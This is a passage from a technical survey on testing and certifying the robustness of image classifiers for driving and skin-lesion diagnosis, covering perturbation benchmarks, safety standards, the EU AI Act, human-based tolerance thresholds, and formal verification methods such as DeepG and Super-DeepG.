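Another way to build the list is to collect the changes other researchers have used. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, searched 2,943 papers and found 38 types of change in 20 relevant sources. They kept 32. They dropped five, including rotation, slanting and mirroring, because the results no longer looked like valid driving pictures, and one because it took too long to compute while a simulated car was moving.

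Leaving out rotation altogether seems too strict. The stated reason is that large angles, such as 180 degrees, turn the road upside down. But a camera tilted by three degrees still produces a valid picture of a road, and a small tilt like this is one of the likelier faults on a real car.

To set the limits, the researchers increased each change until they could no longer understand the scene, then went back one step. They divided the resulting range into five levels and tested two systems. SegFormer assigns every pixel of a picture to a class such as "road" or "vehicle". DAVE-2 is a small network that steers a car and controls its speed. It drove ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds.

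The table shows some of the results, averaged over the five levels. SegFormer's score is the overlap between the area it marks and the true area, divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect score is 1.

| Change | SegFormer score | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Scattered bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
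| Swapped colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Poor results on single pictures did not predict failed drives. The scattered pixels badly degraded SegFormer's output but barely affected the driving network, while the reverse was true of snow in Udacity. Calculated from the published averages for the 31 changes with results on both systems, the correlation between the SegFormer score and the share of completed drives is 0.09 in Udacity and −0.15 in Donkey Car. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none.

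This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two systems contain different networks with different tasks. Testing whether a component's errors predict a system's failures would require measuring DAVE-2's steering errors on single pictures and then letting the same network drive. Even when DAVE-2 drove in both simulators, how dangerous each change was in one correlated only weakly (0.30) with how dangerous it was in the other. However, Lambertenghi and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that tests on recorded pictures miss failures of the whole system.

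There is good reason to expect tests of single pictures to give different results from tests of driving. Udacity shows the network 20 pictures per second, so the network can correct a single bad steering command a twentieth of a second later. A slight pull to the left in every picture looks harmless in a test of single pictures, but it can take the car off the road.

In a second experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues trained both systems further on altered pictures and tested them in simulated weather. The share of roads that DAVE-2 completed rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 35% to 78% in snow. It also rose from 64% to 78% in clear weather, which suggests that part of the gain came from the extra training on new roads rather than from the altered pictures. They didn't give a network the same extra training on unaltered pictures, which would have shown whether this was the case. The retrained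 network also steered less smoothly in most conditions.

### Road standards and the EU AI Act

In 2021, Berghoff and colleagues called for concrete test criteria and a legal duty to meet them. Two international standards for road vehicles now cover the subject, but neither specifies a numerical requirement such as a minimum angle or accuracy.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as low sun blinding a working camera. Manufacturers must look for the conditions that trigger these hazards, including unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria they set and justify themselves. Shahbeigi and colleagues criticise this standard and other frameworks for recognising that robustness matters without explaining how to find the full range of degraded conditions.

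ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) applies the same approach to AI in vehicles. Developers who follow it derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, consider robustness among the component's properties, and argue with evidence that the component meets its requirements. The tolerance again depends on the vehicle and its operational design domain.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Providers must state their system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The Act sets no threshold and leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

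Article 15 matters more for skin-lesion classifiers than for road-sign classifiers. Under the Act as passed in 2024, software that helps diagnose skin cancer normally counts as high-risk, because medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. Cars come under separate type-approval law, and Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. The Commission only has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

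The duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in effect since 27 July 2026, postponed them to these dates.

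## Setting the tolerance by what people can still recognise

Neither the EU AI Act nor the road standards specify how much frost on a lens a classifier must tolerate. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, base the tolerance on human performance. They propose that a change to a picture that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the classifier's either. They measure the tolerance by showing people increasingly degraded pictures until the answers get worse.

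The idea comes from an earlier position paper by Hu, Salay and colleagues, *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*. They gave YOLO v4, a program that finds objects, a street scene with added noise so faint that a standard visibility formula rated it invisible. The program mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car it had missed in the clean picture. Invisible changes shouldn't matter, but it is harder to decide how much visible change a machine should withstand.

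### From 1,470 hazards to eight transformations

Hu and colleagues chose their transformations with a checklist from *CV-HAZOP* (2015), which applies a standard safety procedure, hazard and operability analysis, to computer vision. Engineers divide a process into parts, list the properties of each part and ask what happens if a property departs from its intended value. For vision, the parts are the light sources, the medium the light passes through, the object, the observer (usually a camera) and the algorithm. The camera's focus is one such property, and a fault in it blurs the picture.

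The checklist has 1,470 entries. Hu and colleagues removed those about the algorithm, multiple cameras working together and changes over time, because altering a single image can't reproduce them. This left 954 entries. They then checked 50 transformations from two software collections and found that 45 matched an entry. Of these, 31 can vary continuously in strength. They kept one transformation per entry, which left eight: contrast, brightness, defocus blur, frost, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and two colour changes.

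The checklist gives a good reason for including each of the eight, but they represent only eight of its 954 entries. The test leaves out any hazard that no software effect imitates. *What to Check* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, returns to the problem of selection.

### Measuring visible change

As with the sunlit and dusk roads, the same brightness setting can affect two pictures very differently. Hu and colleagues therefore limit the visible result instead of the parameter. Their measure, visual change, combines two existing formulas:

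Δᵥ(x, x′) = 0, if VSNR(x, x′) = ∞ or VIF(x, x′) > 1

Δᵥ(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′), otherwise

VSNR, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, is infinite if the change is invisible according to its formula. VIF, visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, based on the statistics of natural scenes. It is 1 for a picture as good as the original and above 1 for a better one, so improvements count as no visual change. In one example, brightening a photograph of a car gives a visual change of 0.507, and putting the same photograph out of focus gives 0.985.

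This puts frost, noise and brightness on one scale, whatever parameters the software uses. But the scale measures picture quality, not how easily people recognise the object. In the experiment below, people tolerated defocus blur up to a visual change of 0.98, but random colour changes only up to 0.48. If the scale measured difficulty of recognition, these limits would be about equal. Each transformation therefore needs its own experiment.

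### The two requirements

Let A₀ be a classifier's accuracy on the original pictures and A(t) its accuracy on altered pictures with a visual change of at most t. Correctness-preservation requires

A(t_c) ≥ A₀

where t_c is the largest visual change that leaves people's accuracy intact.

Let S(t) be the share of altered pictures, again with a visual change of at most t, that get the same label as their originals. Prediction-preservation requires

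S(t_p) ≥ S(ε)

where t_p is the largest visual change that leaves people's answers intact and ε is a very small one. For people, Hu and colleagues set ε so that only the least altered 5% of pictures fall below it. This requirement compares a classifier's labels with each other, so testers can check it on pictures for which nobody knows the correct label.

Both requirements concern average-case performance, so neither protects against an attacker. They also compare a classifier's results on altered images only with its own results on the originals. Hu and colleagues give an example of a network whose accuracy on three photographs is one third both before and after brightening. This network satisfies correctness-preservation despite its low accuracy, so someone has to set a minimum accuracy on unaltered images separately.

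### The experiment with 2,000 people

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant then chose between "car" and "not car". The design follows *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Temme and Rauber, 2018), which collected 83,000 judgements of pictures degraded in twelve ways. It found that networks trained on one kind of degradation beat people on exactly that kind but did very badly on others.

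For each transformation, Hu and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs and collected five judgements of every picture, giving 80,000 judgements across all the transformations. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph. A smaller experiment used CIFAR-10 pictures and four of the transformations.

To find t_c, they sorted the altered pictures into intervals of visual change, smoothed the results and looked for the point at which a statistical test showed significantly lower accuracy than on the originals. They found t_p in the same way, using the share of unchanged answers. The table gives the thresholds for ImageNet.

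| Transformation | Correctness (t_c) | Prediction (t_p) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift of red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Random colour changes | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For frost, a classifier's accuracy must not fall up to a visual change of 0.84, and its labels must stay as consistent as they are under minimal change up to 0.91. The brightness figures are less certain because the paper's running text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead.

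The thresholds depend partly on how much data the researchers collected. Suppose people are right about 95% of the originals. With 100 judgements in an interval, the test detects a drop only if accuracy is 90% or lower. With 10,000 judgements, it detects a drop if accuracy is 94.6% or lower. A larger experiment would therefore tend to produce stricter thresholds even if people's eyesight were the same. A better definition would fix the acceptable drop in advance, for example at one percentage point.

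Hu and colleagues repeated the calculation on random subsets with 60% of the pictures to check that their results were stable, and the curves hardly moved. This is only mildly reassuring because they compared each subset with the full set that contains it. They also stress that the thresholds hold only for the same task and the same kind of picture. On CIFAR-10, both frost thresholds are 0.61. The task probably matters at least as much as the kind of picture. People can tell a car from a dog through blur too heavy for them to read whether a speed limit is 30 or 80.

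### How 13 classifiers fared

None of the 13 pretrained classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence. On ImageNet they came close, losing 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy within the tolerated range. On CIFAR-10 they lost 0.8 to 8.0 points. For example, a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 93.6% under JPEG compression that still let people recognise the images.

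The ImageNet verdict depends heavily on the pass mark. The requirement counts as met only if

(A₀ − A(t_c)) + 1.645 · σ ≤ 0

where σ is the standard deviation of the estimated loss. ResNet-50 got 99.53% of the originals right and 99.08% of the noisy pictures, a loss of 0.45 points with a σ of 0.61. A classifier with no loss at all would also have failed, because 1.645 × 0.61 is 1.0. With the same σ, even a perfect score on the noisy pictures would not have been enough, since it is only 0.47 points above 99.53%.

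The test was easier for people than for classifiers, because a drop in human accuracy counted only if it was statistically significant, whereas a classifier passed only if the test showed that its accuracy had not dropped. A safety engineer may want this asymmetry, but it makes the failure of all 13 classifiers weak evidence that machines recognise ImageNet cars less reliably than people do. The larger drops on CIFAR-10 are better evidence.

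Hu and colleagues also compared their ranking with those of existing benchmarks, which apply each transformation at five preset strengths. Under JPEG compression, one CIFAR-10 classifier came first of seven in the benchmark but fifth for correctness-preservation in their ranking. On ImageNet, the differences between classifiers are mostly smaller than the uncertainty, so changes in rank there don't mean much.

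They acknowledge, among other limits, that the human standard may look too hard for machines. They kept it to make the comparison fair, and suggested that training on images from the whole tolerated range might let classifiers meet it.

The group tested that suggestion two years later. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the experiment to 7,718 people, 14 transformations and a choice of 16 classes. They also dropped the thresholds and averaged accuracy over all degrees of visual change:

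R = ∫₀¹ a(v) dv

where a(v) is accuracy at visual change v. None of the networks they tested matched people's accuracy over the whole range, though under Gaussian noise the best three overtook people above a visual change of about 0.85. Retraining a ResNet-50 on about 12,000 altered pictures raised its R under glass blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, from 0.468 to 0.647. By the researchers' index of how far a network reproduces human performance, that is a rise from 57% to 77%. Training helps considerably, but it didn't close the gap.

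Their experiment also suggests that testers could save money by collecting one set of human data for noise and another for blur, because people's accuracy fell in much the same way across four kinds of noise, and likewise across five kinds of blur. The networks reacted differently to different kinds of noise, so testers still have to test them on every kind. Another follow-up, presented at the software-engineering conference ESEC/FSE (2023), extends the approach from classification to finding objects and marking their outlines.

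### Rotation and scale

The position paper listed rotation and scaling among the changes a machine should withstand, but neither is among the eight transformations. VIF suits changes that weaken the local signal or add noise to it. After a rotation, VIF would compare each spot with a different part of the scene. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for other measures for geometric changes.

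The available alternatives have the same difficulty. *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues, 2024) measured when people notice that a photograph has changed. On average, they noticed a rotation at 3.6 degrees and an enlargement at a factor of 1.03. The researchers then converted the same level of visibility into the units of six image-quality formulas, which did not include VIF. On ImageNet photographs, the formulas gave visibility thresholds for rotation of 0.11 to 0.22 degrees, at least 16 times smaller than the rotation people notice.

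Rotation may not need such a formula. Ten degrees is the same change in every picture, unlike a brightness setting, so an experimenter could plot people's accuracy directly against the angle. The 3.6 degrees can't serve as the limit, because people can notice a tilt and still recognise the object.

People seem to recognise objects well at much larger angles. In *Typical viewpoints of objects are better detected than atypical ones*, participants saw objects for about 118 milliseconds on average. They were right 86% of the time when the object had its usual orientation and 83% when it was rotated in the picture plane, a difference that could be due to chance. Answers took 12 milliseconds longer for rotated objects. In *Components of action representations evoked when identifying manipulable objects*, people took 1,139 milliseconds to name upright objects and 1,168 to name rotated ones, and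 made errors on only 1.5% of them.

Rotation in depth, which brings a different side of the object into view, is harder. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 people on computer-generated images of 51 objects, shown upright and turned about any axis. People chose between two names for each image, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the share of correct answers.

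| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, because the researchers had chosen nearly half of the rotated pictures because they fooled another network. On the remaining rotated pictures, the five classifiers averaged 80.0%. All of these models are now old, and Gemini already performed nearly as well as people with unlimited time.

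There is less evidence for size. *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation* reports ten experiments in which 89 people briefly saw cars, ships, motorcycles and animals that varied in position, size and rotation. The kinds of change that made recognition harder were largely the same for people and for two networks. If this holds, a tolerance based on brief viewing would be most lenient for the changes that give classifiers the most trouble. An experiment on size would also have to fix the viewing distance, since people can lean towards the screen to see a small object better.

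None of these experiments gives an angle or zoom factor at which recognition starts to fail, comparable to the 0.84 for frost. Finding one would require an experiment like Hu and colleagues', with angle in place of visual change. People might well recognise everyday objects at every angle of picture-plane rotation.

### Viewing time

People recognise objects in unusual poses much more accurately when they have more time to look. They got 11.6% of the rotated objects wrong with 150 milliseconds and 1.1% with unlimited time, when they took two seconds on average. Ollikka and colleagues therefore object to studies that give people 200 milliseconds and then report that networks perform nearly as well as people.

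Hu and colleagues used the same 200-millisecond limit and defend it as fair to the machine. Shen and colleagues explain that the limit restricts the repeated processing by which the brain refines a first impression, and that an ordinary classifier has no equivalent process. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to compare human and machine vision.

The participants' short viewing time is a poor choice for a safety requirement, which should use the time people have in the actual task. A driver approaching a sign at 50 kilometres per hour takes more than four seconds to get from 80 to 20 metres away, about twenty times as long as the participants had. A dermatologist can study a photograph for minutes. If longer viewing helps people with frost and noise as it does with unusual poses, the published thresholds are too lenient, and a classifier could meet them while failing on pictures that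 an unhurried person finds easy.

### Where people are the wrong standard

The rule sets no requirement for changes that also prevent people from recognising the object. A driving system could miss a pedestrian in glare strong enough to blind a driver and still satisfy it. Yet developers can fit a second kind of sensor or make the car slow down, and regulators may reasonably expect them to.

Skin lesions pose a different problem, because a biopsy can settle the diagnosis even when doctors can't make it by eye. Suppose doctors diagnose 85% of lesions correctly from both sharp and slightly blurred photographs. One classifier uses very fine detail and gets 95% of the sharp photographs right, but only 90% of the blurred ones. Another gets 80% of both right. The first classifier is more accurate than the doctors and the second classifier on both sets, but only the second satisfies correctness-preservation,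 because the first loses accuracy when the photographs are blurred. For such tasks, requiring a minimum accuracy within the tolerance would be better than requiring no loss of accuracy.

In some tasks, a classifier doesn't need to recognise everything a person can. People recognise a car lying on its roof, but a camera that reads licence plates at a car park barrier doesn't have to. Human recognition is most useful as an outer limit for tasks in which people's judgement defines the correct label. If people can no longer tell what a picture shows, testers have no correct label to compare with the classifier's answer. Within that limit, the range of changes a classifier should tolerate depends on where and how it is used.

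### Requirements stated in words

Some changes, such as new clothes on a pedestrian, have no parameter to limit, and the position paper left open how to write a requirement for them. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) offers a method. It starts from a plain-language requirement with a condition and a required behaviour, for example that the car will not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. The other vehicle's colour isn't part of the condition, so changing it shouldn't change the behaviour.

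Let P(x) mean that picture x fulfils the condition and Q(N(x)) that network N then behaves as required. If x_f is the same picture with an irrelevant feature f altered, SeFaR tests whether

(P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x))) ⇒ (P(x_f) ⇒ Q(N(x_f)))

where ⇒ means "implies". In words, a network that meets the requirement on a picture should still meet it after the change.

An expert first arranges the irrelevant features in trees, with branches such as vehicle, colour, blue. An image generator then edits one feature in each picture and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. If the network fails on the edited pictures, a second model describes how they differ from the originals. The program groups these descriptions and tests the most common ones separately. This process revealed that teal vehicles caused failures, although teal wasn't in the expert's tree.

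Mozumder and colleagues tested networks for a simulated car, an experimental rover and pictures from Mars. The simulated car wrongly accelerated in 39.7% of tests with the vehicle ahead recoloured green, and in 10.5% with it changed to a truck. A network for detecting big rocks on Mars missed them in 2.4% of tests with an added dust storm and in none with strong wind or sun glare. Overall, 16.3% of tests revealed a failure. This average doesn't estimate how often the networks fail in use, because it leaves out combinations of requirement and feature that caused no failures in the first round, and later rounds concentrate on features that did.

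The paper also reports that combined changes amplify the weakness, but the amplification is small in this example. For a requirement not to steer left, different lighting caused failures in 29.1% of tests, an altered traffic-light pole in 26.7%, and both together in 51.3%. If the two changes caused failures independently, 48.0% of tests would fail.

A failure counts only if the edited picture still meets the condition. Automatic checks found that 93.4% did. For the simulated car the figure was 91.3%, but the classifiers used for checking were only 94.5% accurate, so some of the apparent violations may be checking errors. The image generator could also leave traces that cause errors in a network trained on simulated scenes. Having the generator redraw each picture without changing any feature would show how many failures come from the editing itself.

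The human experiments give a numerical tolerance for frost or noise, but they can't handle a change such as replacing one vehicle with another. SeFaR can, but it describes changes with words such as "green" or "dust storm", which don't limit how strong the change may be. It also relies on an expert to decide which features are irrelevant. That is easy for the colour of a car ahead. The type of vehicle is harder to judge, because a driver may pass a stopped truck but not a stopped school bus.

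## Proving robustness to rotation and scaling with pixel bounds

SeFaR and the experiments with people test a limited number of altered pictures. Rotation and scaling have exact formulas, so a program can prove that no angle or zoom factor in a range changes the classifier's label.

Testing a grid of angles can't prove robustness to rotation, however fine the grid is, because errors can occur between grid points. A tester can prove robustness to whole-pixel shifts of up to 3 pixels by checking all 49 of them, but can't check the infinitely many angles between 4 and 5 degrees.

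A proof therefore has to show that the classifier gives the right label to every picture in a set that contains all the rotated versions. A norm ball is the simplest such set, but it is far too large here, as it was for brightness shifts. If a rotation turns a single black pixel white, the limit on the maximum norm has to be 1, and the ball then contains every possible picture. Even with a limit of 0.5, the ball around any picture contains the grey picture in which every value is 0.5. No classifier could pass this test for both a picture of a cat and a picture of a stop sign, because the grey picture would need both labels.

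A better method gives each pixel its own interval, from the lowest to the highest value it takes under rotation. A pixel in the middle of a clear sky then gets a narrow interval, and a pixel at the edge of a sign gets a wide one. But the intervals still allow images that no rotation produces, such as one in which a pixel has its value at −10 degrees and its neighbour has its value at +10 degrees.

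### DeepG's bounds for one pixel

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the intervals with straight lines. Their program, DeepG, looks for two lines that enclose the value p of a pixel at every angle φ in a range:

wφ + b ≤ p(φ) ≤ w′φ + b′

The paper's example is one pixel of a handwritten digit rotated by up to 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians. DeepG first computes the pixel's value at five random angles. It then fits the lower line by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. The line must not rise above any sample, and its average distance from the samples should be as small as possible. The result is 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the rotation angle in radians.

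| Angle in radians (degrees) | Pixel value | Fitted line | Shifted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (5.7°) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 (11.5°) | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 (22.9°) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 (28.6°) | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 (40.1°) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The fitted line is a valid lower bound at the five samples but not across the whole range. At an angle of 0 it gives 1.07, which is above the maximum pixel brightness of 1. DeepG therefore has to find the most that the line rises above the true value anywhere in the range.

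For this, DeepG needs a limit on how fast the pixel's value can change, called a Lipschitz constant, which it calculates from the formulas for rotation and interpolation. Suppose the difference between the line and the pixel's value can change by at most 2 per radian. If DeepG measures the difference at the middle of a piece 0.02 radians wide, every angle in that piece is within 0.01 radians of the measurement, so the difference can be at most 0.02 larger anywhere in the piece. DeepG keeps splitting the pieces where the difference could be largest until the remaining uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance.

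In the example, the tolerance is 0.02 and DeepG finds that the line is too high by between 0.08 and 0.10. It lowers the line by 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is a valid lower bound at every angle from 0 to 45 degrees. The same procedure produces the upper line. The best one for these five samples is 1.02 − 0.25φ before correction.

Halfway through the range, the shifted lower line and the uncorrected upper line are 0.31 apart. Constant bounds would be at least 0.54 apart at every angle, because the brightest and darkest samples differ by that much.

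Poorly chosen samples lead to a larger shift, which loosens the bounds but keeps the proof valid. In practice, a modest number of samples is enough. In a test that combined rotation and scaling, Balunović and colleagues certified 96.5% of pictures in 1.2 seconds with 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01. Using 10,000 samples and a tolerance a thousand times smaller raised this to 98.2% but took 46.1 seconds.

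### From pixel bounds to a label

A second program, the verifier, then passes the bounds through the network layer by layer. An invented example shows why lines help here. Let φ run from 0 to 1, and suppose that two pixels A and B have the bounds

0.2 + 0.5φ ≤ A ≤ 0.3 + 0.5φ

0.1 + 0.5φ ≤ B ≤ 0.2 + 0.5φ

and that a unit in the first layer computes A − B. With intervals, A lies between 0.2 and 0.8 and B between 0.1 and 0.7, so A − B could be anything from −0.5 to 0.7. With lines, the lowest possible value is (0.2 + 0.5φ) − (0.2 + 0.5φ) = 0 and the highest is 0.2. The angle cancels out because both pixels belong to the same rotated picture.

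Most networks then set negative values to zero. If the bounds show that a value is always positive or always negative, this step is exact. If the value z could lie anywhere between −1 and 3, the verifier needs new lines to bound the result, such as 0.75(z + 1) as an upper bound. These lines allow some values that the network can't produce, and this error builds up from layer to layer.

The last layer gives a score for every class. The proof succeeds if

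lower bound of the correct class's score > upper bound of every other class's score

Balunović and colleagues tested both kinds of bounds on CIFAR-10 photographs rotated by up to 10 degrees either way. They proved robustness for 87.8% of the correctly classified pictures with linear bounds, but for only 28.4% with interval bounds. When they combined rotation with shearing, which slants the picture, they proved robustness for 54.2% with linear bounds and for none with interval bounds.

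### What Super-DeepG changed

DeepG is precise but slow. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) present a faster version, Super-DeepG. They work at Airbus and ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, and want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Super-DeepG keeps DeepG's bounds but replaces its two slowest procedures with calculations that a graphics processor can do for all pixels at once.

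One replacement changes how the lines are fitted. The best lower line touches at least one sample, because otherwise it could move up and fit better. Super-DeepG therefore finds the best permitted slope through each sample and keeps the best of these lines. In the example above, the slopes from the first sample to the other four are −0.10, −0.20, −0.48 and −0.90. A line through the first sample stays below the others only if its slope is −0.90 or lower. The best of these slopes is −0.90, which gives the same line that DeepG found.

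The other replacement concerns the shift. Instead of cutting up the range again and again, Super-DeepG divides it once into N equal pieces, with

N ≥ L · (width of the range) / (2ε)

where L is the limit on the rate of change and ε the tolerance. For a one-degree range on CIFAR-10, with L at 22.2 per radian and ε at 0.0001, this takes about 1,900 pieces. This is a grid too, but the limit L covers the angles between its points.

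| Images and range | Clean accuracy | Certified, DeepG | Certified, Super-DeepG | Seconds per image, DeepG | Seconds per image, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 211 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,390 | 7.58 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248 | 0.83 |
| TinyImageNet, rotation ±5° | 59% | not run | 18% | not run | 3.73 |

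TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and according to Cohen and colleagues DeepG is too slow for it. The certified share here is a percentage of all pictures, including those the network gets wrong without rotation. The 65% for CIFAR-10 rotation is therefore the same result as the 87.8% above, which is a percentage of only the 74% of pictures that the network gets right without rotation.

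All of these figures come from the first 100 test images. If those were a random sample, the 65% would be compatible with a true share of about 55% to 74%, and the 18% with about 12% to 27%. Samples of this size can be misleading. For a combination of four small changes, *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) certified 49% of the 100 CIFAR-10 images that DeepG's developers had used, but only 42.3% of the full 10,000.

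The scaling range of ±1% is very narrow. It covers zoom factors from 0.99 to 1.01, which move the edge of a 32-pixel image by at most about a sixth of a pixel. A road sign appears four times as wide at 20 metres as at 80, and covering that change would take about 70 consecutive ranges of this size.

The speed comparison overstates Super-DeepG's advantage. Its CIFAR-10 rotation proof was 315 times faster than DeepG's, but DeepG ran on an older processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics card. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that DeepG was slower on their machine than in its original paper. Yang and colleagues, using newer hardware, timed DeepG at 78 seconds per image for the same range and certified share. Super-DeepG's 7.58 seconds is about ten times faster than that. With only 10 samples per pixel, Super-DeepG took 1.90 seconds and still certified 65%.

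### Splitting the range

All the proofs in the table split the range into smaller pieces and prove each one separately. For CIFAR-10 rotation, both programs divide the 20 degrees into 20 one-degree pieces. A picture counts as proved for the whole range only if the proof succeeds on every piece.

Shorter pieces help because a pixel's value changes almost in a straight line over a small enough range. Halving the length of a piece roughly halves the distance between constant bounds. Where the pixel's value changes smoothly, halving the length also cuts the gap between the curve and the best linear bounds to about a quarter. On MNIST, Super-DeepG certified 86% of digits with 6-degree pieces and 98% with 1-degree pieces. The 98% were all the digits that the network had classified correctly.

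Yang and colleagues relied on splitting even more. Their fast geometric verifier (FGV) uses constant bounds and calculates each step of the transformation with ranges instead of single numbers. Their example scales a 3×3 image by up to 2% either way. The upper left pixel has the value 0.55, and the nearest pixels have 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49. In the interpolation, the corner pixel's weight lies between 0.96 and 1.00, and the weights of its two direct neighbours lie between 0 and 0.02. Adding the lowest contributions gives a lower bound of 0.53 for the pixel's new value, and adding the highest gives an upper bound of 0.57.

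The true value never exceeds 0.55, because the neighbours gain weight only when the corner pixel loses it. FGV does not account for this connection, so its range is about twice as wide as it needs to be. But it has to calculate the weights only once for all images of the same size.

FGV works well on networks trained for it. Yang and colleagues did this by adding the verifier's worst-case scores to the training loss, so that the network learns to keep the same label throughout the bounds. Cohen and colleagues compared FGV with Super-DeepG on a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, for rotations of up to 10 degrees. FGV certified 63.2% of pictures in 1.04 seconds each, and Super-DeepG certified 63.1% in 0.97 seconds each. FGV had to divide the rotation range into 100,000 pieces of 0.0002 degrees, while Super-DeepG needed only 1,600 pieces.

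On the network in the table above, which had no such training, FGV certified 23% with pieces of 0.00002 degrees. Pieces ten times smaller took 443 seconds per picture and did not increase that percentage, whereas Super-DeepG certified 65% in 1.90 seconds. Rounding may be part of the reason smaller pieces did not help, since angles this small are close to the precision limit of the 32-bit numbers that graphics processors usually use.

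Yang and colleagues also tested a network that steers a car, rotating its camera pictures by up to 2 degrees. With ordinary training, the bounds on the steering angle were 180 degrees apart on average, so they ruled out nothing. After training with FGV, the bounds were 5.4 degrees apart.

The piecewise-linear method (PWL) instead tightens each pixel's bounds. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, use two or more lines on each side, and the pixel's value must stay above all the lower lines and below all the upper ones. In the example from DeepG, the upper line 1.02 − 0.25φ fits poorly at 0.7 radians, where it gives 0.85 but the pixel's value is only 0.44. Adding the line through the last two samples, 1.665 − 1.75φ, lowers the upper bound there to 0.44, before any correction. A second lower line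 would not help, because the samples bulge upwards between the two ends and the existing line already touches both end samples.

Batten and colleagues certified 92.9% of correctly classified MNIST digits against rotations of up to 30 degrees, compared with 87.8% for DeepG. Part of the gain came from their more exact verifier, which certified 90.8% with single lines, so the extra lines account for less than half of the gain.

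They kept the number of pieces small because every piece requires another run of the verifier. Super-DeepG's results suggest that finer splitting works better for a single parameter. With ten pieces each, PWL certified 91 of 100 digits and Super-DeepG certified 86. With 60 pieces, Super-DeepG certified 98 digits in 0.40 seconds each, while PWL's published time with ten pieces is 28.3 seconds.

### Several parameters at once

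Splitting takes a lot of computation when a picture can change in several ways at once. If Super-DeepG divides the range of each parameter into N pieces to calculate the shift, d parameters give N to the power of d cells. With 250 pieces per parameter, rotation alone needs 250 cells, rotation with scaling needs 62,500, and four parameters need 3.9 billion. The number of separate verifier runs grows in the same way.

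Bounds also become looser with several parameters, because a flat surface has to fit a more complicated shape. DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified MNIST digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees. On a different network, it certified 34.0% for rotations of only 5 degrees combined with 5% changes in scale and contrast and a brightness shift of 0.01.

Training a network for the proof helps here too. Yang and colleagues certified 92.6% of digits for the same four changes on a network trained with FGV's bounds. On CIFAR-10, they certified 42.3% of pictures, but only for up to 1 degree of rotation, 1% of scaling, 1% of contrast and a brightness shift of 0.001, which is about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image.

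Cohen and colleagues report no results for combined transformations. The closest result is for a shift of up to one pixel both horizontally and vertically, which has two parameters. Super-DeepG certified 98% of MNIST digits against this shift, taking 1.34 seconds per digit. Durand and colleagues treat camera movement in three dimensions, which has up to six parameters.

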